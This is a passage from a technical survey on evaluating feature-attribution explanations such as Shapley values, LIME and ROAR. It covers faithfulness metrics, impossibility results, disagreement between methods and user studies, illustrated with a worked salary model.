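For a model that reads a table, both depend on what replaces the removed values. For the person with P = 1 and F = 2, removing parental income moves the prediction from 5 to 6 if the analyst redraws income from the whole population, but only to 5.2 if the analyst redraws it given F = 2. Removing funding moves the prediction to −1 with the first kind of redraw and leaves it at 5 with the second. Funding therefore ranks above income with the first kind of redraw and below it with the second. Marginal and conditional Shapley values differ in this same choice of redraw, so a removal test cannot settle the dispute between them.

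Interactions between features complicate these tests even when everyone agrees on what value should replace a removed feature. Suppose f = max(x₁, x₂), both inputs are 1, and removed features are set to 0. Revealing either feature first raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and revealing the other then adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Yet removing either feature alone leaves the prediction at 1, and it falls to 0 only when both are removed.

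An explanation that names only x₁ has a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible score here, because x₂ keeps the prediction at 1. Its sufficiency is also 0, the best possible score, because x₁ alone is enough to keep the prediction at 1. The answer key of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues assigns no importance to either feature if each counts as a separate component.

### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the list of important features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also tests the numbers. For an explanation φ and a random change I, subtracted from the input x, infidelity is

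E[(I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²].

The term I · φ multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's number and adds up the results. The sum is the change in the prediction that the explanation implies, and the square brackets contain the actual change. Lower infidelity is better. Because the salary model is linear, the slopes −1 and 3 have an infidelity of 0 whatever the changes. To test shares instead of slopes, the analyst can set each entry of I to 1 if the feature is removed and 0 if it stays.

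The user has to choose the distribution of I, and Yeh and colleagues prove that this choice determines which explanation wins:

- For a tiny change to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient, which is the list of the model's slopes at x.
- For setting one feature at a time to zero, it is the list of drops in the prediction that follow.
- For removing random sets of features, drawn with the Shapley weights that KernelSHAP uses, it is the Shapley values.
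- For moving all the features to a baseline at once, it is any explanation whose shares add up to the change in the prediction.

The last choice makes the test very easy to pass. In the salary example, with a baseline of P = 0 and F = 0, any two shares that add up to 5 get a perfect score, including −1 and 6, 2.4 and 2.6, and 5 and 0.

Removing one feature at a time is a stricter test, but which explanation scores best then depends on how the removed feature is redrawn. Independent redrawing produces drops of −1 for income and 6 for funding, while conditional redrawing produces −0.2 and 0. If the analyst instead uses the causal graph to redraw each feature after setting the other, the drops are −1 and 0. The table gives the average squared difference between the shares and these drops.

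| Shares of P and F | Independent redraw | Conditional redraw | Causal redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: −1 and 6 | 0 | 18.32 | 18 |
| Conditional: 2.4 and 2.6 | 11.56 | 6.76 | 9.16 |
| Causal: 2 and 3 | 9 | 6.92 | 9 |

Each kind of Shapley value comes closest to the drops when features are redrawn by the method that kind uses. This is always true with two features, because the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their drops, and among all pairs of values with the same total, the pair with that difference is closest to the drops.

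For max(x₁, x₂), a test that removes one feature at a time favours an explanation that gives both features zero. That explanation has an infidelity of 0, compared with 0.25 for the Shapley values of ½ and ½. If the test also removes both features together, with equal weight on all three removals, it favours the Shapley values, which have an infidelity of 0.17, compared with 0.33 for the zeros.

### One model, three winners

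In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026), Shanklin, Němeček and Biega show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features. The score is 20 when all four are present, and removing one of them lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Adding a feature never lowers the score. They compare three explanations, and use each one's two highest-rated features to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

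| Attributions | Named features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one of the three measures. The first exactly matches the effect of removing each of the four features individually, but it comes last on the other two measures. The first feature matters a great deal when the other three are present, but the first two features on their own produce a score of only 1, while the third and fourth produce 6.

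The example is artificial, so it proves that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do. Shanklin and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from comparing eight published measures. In their view, an explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but a list of attributions doesn't specify a claim. It may mean that the prediction depends on the top features, that those features are enough to support it, or that each number predicts a change. Which meaning is appropriate depends on the purpose of the explanation.

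They apply this to the US legal requirement that lenders state the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values, calculated against an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone, while late payments and recent credit inquiries separately add 3 and 2.5.

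| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor. Ranking factors by the last column would solve this case but fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, as with max(x₁, x₂). If both are bad, correcting one alone changes nothing, so the notice would mention neither.

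Shanklin and colleagues think the law's purpose supports comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold but doesn't settle how to treat interactions. A lender could avoid part of the problem by checking both columns before sending the notice.

### Retraining without the feature

When a removal test lowers accuracy, the model may have lost information, or it may simply be reacting to inputs unlike any in its training data. Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate the two:

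1. Use the explanation method to rank the features of every case, in both the training and test data.
2. Replace the top-ranked features, for example the top 30%, with an uninformative value such as the average.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test cases. A steeper fall counts in favour of the explanation method.

Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore occurred because the altered photographs looked unfamiliar to the network.

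They also simulated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked those four last, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed all 12 uninformative features. On real photographs, the basic methods they tested, including gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

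Retraining has a drawback, as the salary model shows. If the original model was accurate, retraining it without parental income gives 2.6F, which predicts 5.2, the same value that conditional redrawing gave. Retraining avoids strange inputs by letting the remaining features stand in for the missing one, so choosing to retrain means siding with the conditional approach in the dispute.

The retrained model also differs from the one the analyst wanted to explain. Suppose the outcome is P and the original model is f = P. After P is removed, a retrained model can use 0.4F and still explain 80% of the variance. If funding were an exact copy of income, removing the only feature the original model used would not reduce the retrained model's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest testing at several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy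 is removed.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that an explanation method can improve its score while conveying less about the model. In the paper's simplest example, the outcome equals the first of two independent yes-or-no features. One method correctly names the feature each model relies on, which for half of the models is the second. Another method always names the first feature without looking at the model. It gets the better score because removing the first feature always destroys the information about the outcome.

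The same thing happened with real images when Song and colleagues blurred the maps that mark important pixels. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 74 with another. This is probably because blurred maps mark whole patches for removal, and a retrained network can't reconstruct a patch's content from neighbouring pixels. In pictures of birds, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. Tables have no neighbouring pixels, but the two-feature example applies to them directly.

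### Tests over equally accurate models

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tried to test explanations without knowing the correct answers. They borrowed metamorphic testing from software testing, which checks whether outputs relate to each other as expected. For instance, if an explanation gives one feature more weight than another, changing the first should change the prediction more than changing the second.

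The study, published in June 2026, trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality. Such a group is called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The table shows the results for SHAP and LIME. All rows except the second give violation rates, for which lower is better.

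| Test | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between attributions and movements | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Models with the same top feature respond in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few pairs |
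| Low-ranked features have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Movements are in proportion to attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions would have a rank correlation of about 0, so both methods convey information about the models. The rankings are much better for housing than for wine, whose 11 chemical measurements are correlated. In both datasets, the size of an attribution is a poor guide to the size of the movement. The alarming figures in the fourth row cover few cases, because at most 12% of model pairs disagreed about the top feature.

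Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method failed, and the salary model shows why. For a graduate with P = 1 and F = 0.2, the marginal Shapley values are −1 and 0.6, so income ranks first. But shifting income by one standard deviation changes the prediction by 1, while a one-standard-deviation shift in funding changes it by 6.7. The Shapley values correctly divide up the gap from the average, but they fail the first test because it measures slopes. LIME's numbers are more like slopes, which may explain some of its small lead.

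*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one model relies more on the first of two features and an equally accurate model relies more on the second, a ranking that includes both features and stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of the models.

### Intervening inside a language model

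Researchers also apply attribution methods to the internal features of neural networks, where they can test a claim about a feature by changing it. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP this way on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They obtained 32,768 features at one layer from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a long list of mostly inactive features.

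They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive or negative, and used SHAP to explain the probe. They then took 116 features that the probe used and that were active reasonably often. For each one, they raised its activity inside the language model and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

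SHAP's ranking had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of these changes and −0.054 with their signed values, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's plain weights had a correlation of 0.410 with the signed values and no significant correlation with the sizes. When the probe was a small neural network, SHAP's results were similar, with a correlation of 0.279 for size and no significant correlation for signed values.

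This is not necessarily a simple failure of SHAP, because the explanations describe the probe, while the interventions test the language model, which may use a feature differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately chose this setup to find out whether the explanations hold for the language model.

The other reason is that they averaged signed SHAP values over many sentences. With a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value depends on how far its activity is above or below average, so the positive and negative values nearly cancel. The sign of the remainder depends largely on chance differences between the 2,000 sentences they explained and the 100 they used to compute the average activity. In the salary model, the marginal shares of parental income likewise average 0 over the population, although its slope is −1 for everyone.

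The results for individual sentences fit this account. A separate test on 100 sentences switched features off one at a time. Each sentence's own SHAP values had an average correlation of 0.144 with the signed effects of its active features, which is still weak, compared with −0.311 for the averaged values.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features whose activity had changed from the other features with an AUC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was only 0.520. They suggest that the effect of a deletion spreads over many features, each changing too little to detect.

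### When shares do no better than guessing

A low score in an experiment may be due to the particular model or dataset. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether someone who sees only a feature's share can tell how the prediction would respond if that feature changed by up to some amount δ. For example, a rejected applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a developer might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

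The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a set of baseline cases.
- The method is linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the share that its own term would get alone.
- Some baseline cases lie outside the range of changes in question.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow bent straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks can do this.

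Let sensitivity be the probability of correctly detecting a behaviour, such as a rising prediction, and specificity the probability of correctly ruling it out. Both refer to the worst case over the possible models. The theorem states that, for any rule based on the share,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives ½ for both and so does equally well.

The proof relies on the fact that if a model uses only one feature, completeness makes that feature's share equal to f(x) minus the average of f. Raising or lowering the model's predictions far from x changes this average, and can give the share any value, without changing the model near x. The feature can therefore have the same share in two models even if one rises near x and the other falls.

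For example, let f(x) = x² − x and x = 1, with baseline cases whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6. The prediction is 0 and the average is 0.6, so the share is −0.6. The slope at x = 1 is +1, so a small increase in x would raise the prediction, although a reader might infer the opposite from the negative share.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the share has the wrong sign 25% to 50% of the time under mild conditions on the baseline. In the example above, with n = 2, the sign is wrong whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, or about 30% of the time.

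They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. Mistaking a Shapley value near zero for evidence of no effect has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and others took such values to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

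The theorem covers marginal Shapley values. Conditional and causal values don't meet its definition of linear when features are correlated, since both can give parental income half the credit in the model f = 3F. But when features are independent, all three kinds of value are the same, so the theorem applies to them all. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving a single score to the whole group.

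The theorem concerns the use of Shapley values to predict what a change would do. They still divide a gap correctly, and predicting the effect of a change is still possible in some cases. In a linear model, dividing a feature's share by its distance from the mean gives the slope, so funding's share of 6 and distance of 2 give a slope of 3. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient gives the effect without error.

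An auditor can query the model directly. Suppose that a prediction can't change faster than its inputs, and that the auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the prediction by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random queries detect such a feature with a probability of 92% and produce no false positives. An ICE curve consists of such queries. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

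## Do explanations agree with one another, and do they help people?

An explanation can match the model and still change when the analyst runs the software again. It can also conflict with another method's explanation, or fail to help its reader make better decisions.

### Running the same method twice

LIME fits its surrogate to randomly drawn artificial cases, so each run gives slightly different coefficients. If two features have nearly equal coefficients, their order can change between runs. A user who asks for the top five features may therefore get a different fifth feature on the next run, even though the model and the person are the same.

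The usual measure of repeatability is the Jaccard overlap of the k most important features in two runs, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If one run names income, debt and age, and another names income, debt and occupation, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The score ranges from 0 for lists with no features in common to 1 for lists with the same features, and the order of the features doesn't affect it.

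In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (November 2026), El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues measured this overlap for models that detect attacks on computer networks. They trained a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees on each of four datasets. SHAP's overlap was 1 for all 12 models. The table shows LIME's overlap, averaged over the three models for each dataset.

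| Dataset | Standard LIME | LIME with traffic rules |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Standard LIME can create traffic that could never occur, such as a record whose average packet is longer than its longest packet. The version with rules first draws a network protocol and takes the categorical values from real records that use that protocol. It then varies the numerical values and corrects anything that breaks a rule.

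El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasize the six models for which overlap fell from 1 to an average of 0.575, but it rose from 0.31 to 0.58 for the other six. The rules therefore removed the large differences between datasets rather than making LIME less repeatable in general. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the new sampling procedure, and it doesn't explain why standard LIME had perfect overlap on two datasets. The paper also omits k and the number of repeats. An overlap of 0.5 means that one feature changed if k is 3, but five changed if k is 15.

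SHAP scored 1 because the researchers fixed everything that could vary between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead drew a new set of 100 background cases for each run. SHAP uses these cases to fill in absent features. In one example, a model rejected a loan applicant with high confidence. For this same model and applicant, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

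In the salary model, for example, funding's marginal share is 3 × (2 − average funding in the background cases). This share varies around 6, with a standard deviation of about 0.67 for 100 background cases and 0.21 for 1,000. That variation matters little when the two features' shares are −1 and 6. But a graduate with P = 0.5 and F = 0.2 has shares of −0.5 and 0.6, so repeated runs with 100 background cases would often rank the two features differently.

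Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than new background cases did on datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while the reverse was true on datasets with about 45,000. Some of the variation may have come from the random choice of feature sets, which the researchers couldn't fully control. Replacing the background cases with a few cluster centres made the explanations more stable, but sometimes moved them far from those based on the full training data.

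Patel found much smaller differences in census data. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three features usually stayed the same.

### Running two methods on one prediction

In interviews by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 21 of 25 data scientists had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Almost all of them thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They cared instead about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top k features of two explanations:

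- Feature agreement is the fraction of features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features with the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two compare how the explanations order the features that the user selects. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

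For the person with P = 1 and F = 2, the marginal Shapley values are −1 for parental income and 6 for funding, and the conditional ones are 2.4 and 2.6. Funding ranks first under both methods, so feature agreement, rank agreement and both measures of order are perfect, but sign agreement is only ½. An analyst who reported only the rank correlation would miss that parental income counts against this person in the marginal values and for them in the conditional ones.

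Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images, and found that agreement varied widely. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were patches of the image.

The researchers then showed 25 people pairs of explanations for COMPAS risk predictions and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants' reasons for choosing a method included its theory or publication date (33%), a better match with their intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no solution and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted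 the model. From these 14, the paper reports that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no way to settle disagreements.

Newer comparisons also find disagreement. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features for a credit-risk model, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, which could be due to chance. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' work, the rank correlation between LIME and SHAP was −0.14 for one of the neural networks.

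### Different questions or noise

Taking more samples reduces random error, but two methods that measure different quantities can still give different results. Even with unlimited data, the marginal share of parental income would be −1 and the conditional share 2.4.

Most of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found was probably of this kind. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they calculated the Shapley values from every possible set of the seven features. On the same data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. The first pair measures slopes, while the second also accounts for how far each feature is from a reference value.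 In the salary model, with both features' averages as the reference, the slopes are −1 and 3, and multiplying them by the distances gives −1 and 6.

Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks for two conflicting explanations:

1. Check that both explain the same output and define the features in the same way.
2. Compare how the methods fill in absent features and what reference they use.
3. Measure each method's sampling error by comparing it with a run that uses many more samples.
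4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference.

Patel likewise recommends comparing any effect of data preparation with the difference between two unchanged runs.

Explanations can also differ because they describe different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, and in 8% all three did. Ten runs of TreeSHAP on the same model and input gave identical values, so sampling noise did not cause these differences.

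Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that they are right. LIME and marginal SHAP both query models on unrealistic inputs, so they can share the resulting errors. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats agreement as something developers can train into a model. Such training may make the explanations less confusing, but it doesn't show that any of them answers the user's question.

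### Explanations that raised confidence but not accuracy

The most direct evidence on whether Shapley values help people comes from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026), an audit that compared eight kinds of Shapley value, including the marginal and conditional ones. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

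Participants saw the model's risk score for each case. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest shares and short written reasons, both based on one kind of Shapley value. They then decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The layout stayed the same, so differences between conditions should come from the content of the explanations.

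The table gives odds ratios for five of the eight kinds. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each kind with seeing no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average over all explanations. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| How absent features are filled | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal distribution | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn independently | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
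| Conditional distribution | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from a case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

No kind of Shapley value reliably improved accuracy in the audit, but the estimates are imprecise. For independently drawn features, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

Confidence rose most with the conditional values and with those based on a case with a different prediction. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may therefore encourage people to trust a model too much. They write in their abstract that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". This is too strong, because the estimated increase for marginal values was small and could be due to chance.

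The researchers trained neural networks to approximate the Shapley values so they could produce explanations within milliseconds. When checked against a slower calculation, the networks identified the correct top feature only 63% of the time for conditional values and 53% of the time for values based on a different prediction. These two kinds raised confidence the most but were the least accurately calculated, which makes the result more worrying. The audit didn't test whether participants could notice such errors.

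Standard scores didn't predict which explanations people would find useful. The audit measured, among other things, how the model's certainty changed when the most important features were removed, how stable the explanations were and how strongly they concentrated on a few features. None of these scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that such scores are useful for debugging but can't replace studies with people.

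In an earlier study, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), none of the explanations helped the 173 participants guess a model's predictions for written reviews. Some did help participants edit a review to make the model less confident, which shows that the benefit can depend on the task.

### How people misread plots and shares

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain the information they want. Nine interview participants examined predictions about applications for a higher credit limit, along with SHAP values, ICE curves and an example of changes that would alter the decision. They generally understood what each explanation showed, but often answered questions it didn't cover by guessing how the explanation worked. Some treated the shape of an ICE curve as evidence of how important the feature was for the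 prediction.

A related mistake is to assume that someone should increase a feature because its share is negative. In the salary model, raising parental income would lower the prediction further if funding stayed fixed.

Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question, then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognize unsupported conclusions from SHAP values and ICE curves.

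Experts can also find explanations hard to understand. In the study of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that plots interactions between features, all the participants had extensive experience with machine learning. They all struggled with the display of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt they understood it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the EU's data protection law. Some found SHAP plots uninformative, too difficult or potentially misleading, and one thought written text would suit consumers better.

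Showing the data alongside a plot may help. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a display with a partial dependence curve above a bar chart of the feature's distribution, which lets a doctor see where the curve is based on few patients. All the participants were interested in the display, but two experts warned that users who don't know enough about AI might not understand how the two charts relate. A chart of one feature can't show unrealistic combinations of several features.

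No published user study appears to compare direct with total effects. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues excluded causal Shapley values because the method needs strong causal assumptions and too much computing time for the systems they studied. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave 20 novices and experts partial dependence plots, KernelSHAP and permutation importance, but aimed to measure usability and satisfaction. The closest study may be *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022), which examined whether explanations of a model change people's beliefs about causes in the world, and whether a written note can correct this.

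The claim by Heskes and colleagues that causal explanations are more natural therefore remains untested. A simple test would be to show some people the direct curve for parental income and others the total curve, then ask both groups what the model would predict if a family became richer and its school's funding rose as a result.

### What to report with an explanation

A developer can build a model that misleads these explanation methods, so an auditor shouldn't clear a model based on its explanations alone. The auditor should also compare the model's decisions across groups of real cases, and needs to know exactly how the developer produced any explanations it supplies.

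Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that divide a prediction among features. The table applies the checklist's main items to the marginal Shapley values for the person with P = 1 and F = 2.

| What to state | Salary example |
|---|---|
| Model, output and case | f = 3F − P; predicted salary for P = 1 and F = 2 |
| Features | Parental income and school funding, without binning |
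| Comparison | Average prediction for 1,000 randomly chosen graduates |
| Treatment of absent features | Drawn from the marginal distribution |
| Calculation and uncertainty | All four sets of features; shares of −1 and 6, with standard deviations of about 0.03 and 0.21 |
| Test against the model | Setting income to its average raises the prediction by 1; doing the same for funding lowers it by 6 |
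| Known weaknesses | The features have a correlation of 0.89, so some inputs are unrealistic |

The checklist also includes the method's mathematical properties and a check that scrambling the model's parameters changes the explanation. For methods that use random samples, it includes the random seeds, so that others can repeat the calculation exactly. If an analyst averages explanations over several models, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends also reporting the standard deviation across models or how often each feature appears among the top k. An average alone could hide a feature that one model relies on heavily and another ignores.

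Sarpong and Commey mostly leave causal methods aside. A report of a causal plot or share should also include the graph, its source and the results under other plausible graphs. For parental income, this would mean reporting that the total effect on the prediction is 5 if income affects funding and −1 if it doesn't.

The findings of Xuan and colleagues are a good reason to warn readers about the most likely misreading. In the salary example, that would be mistaking funding's share of 6 for the effect of one more unit of funding.
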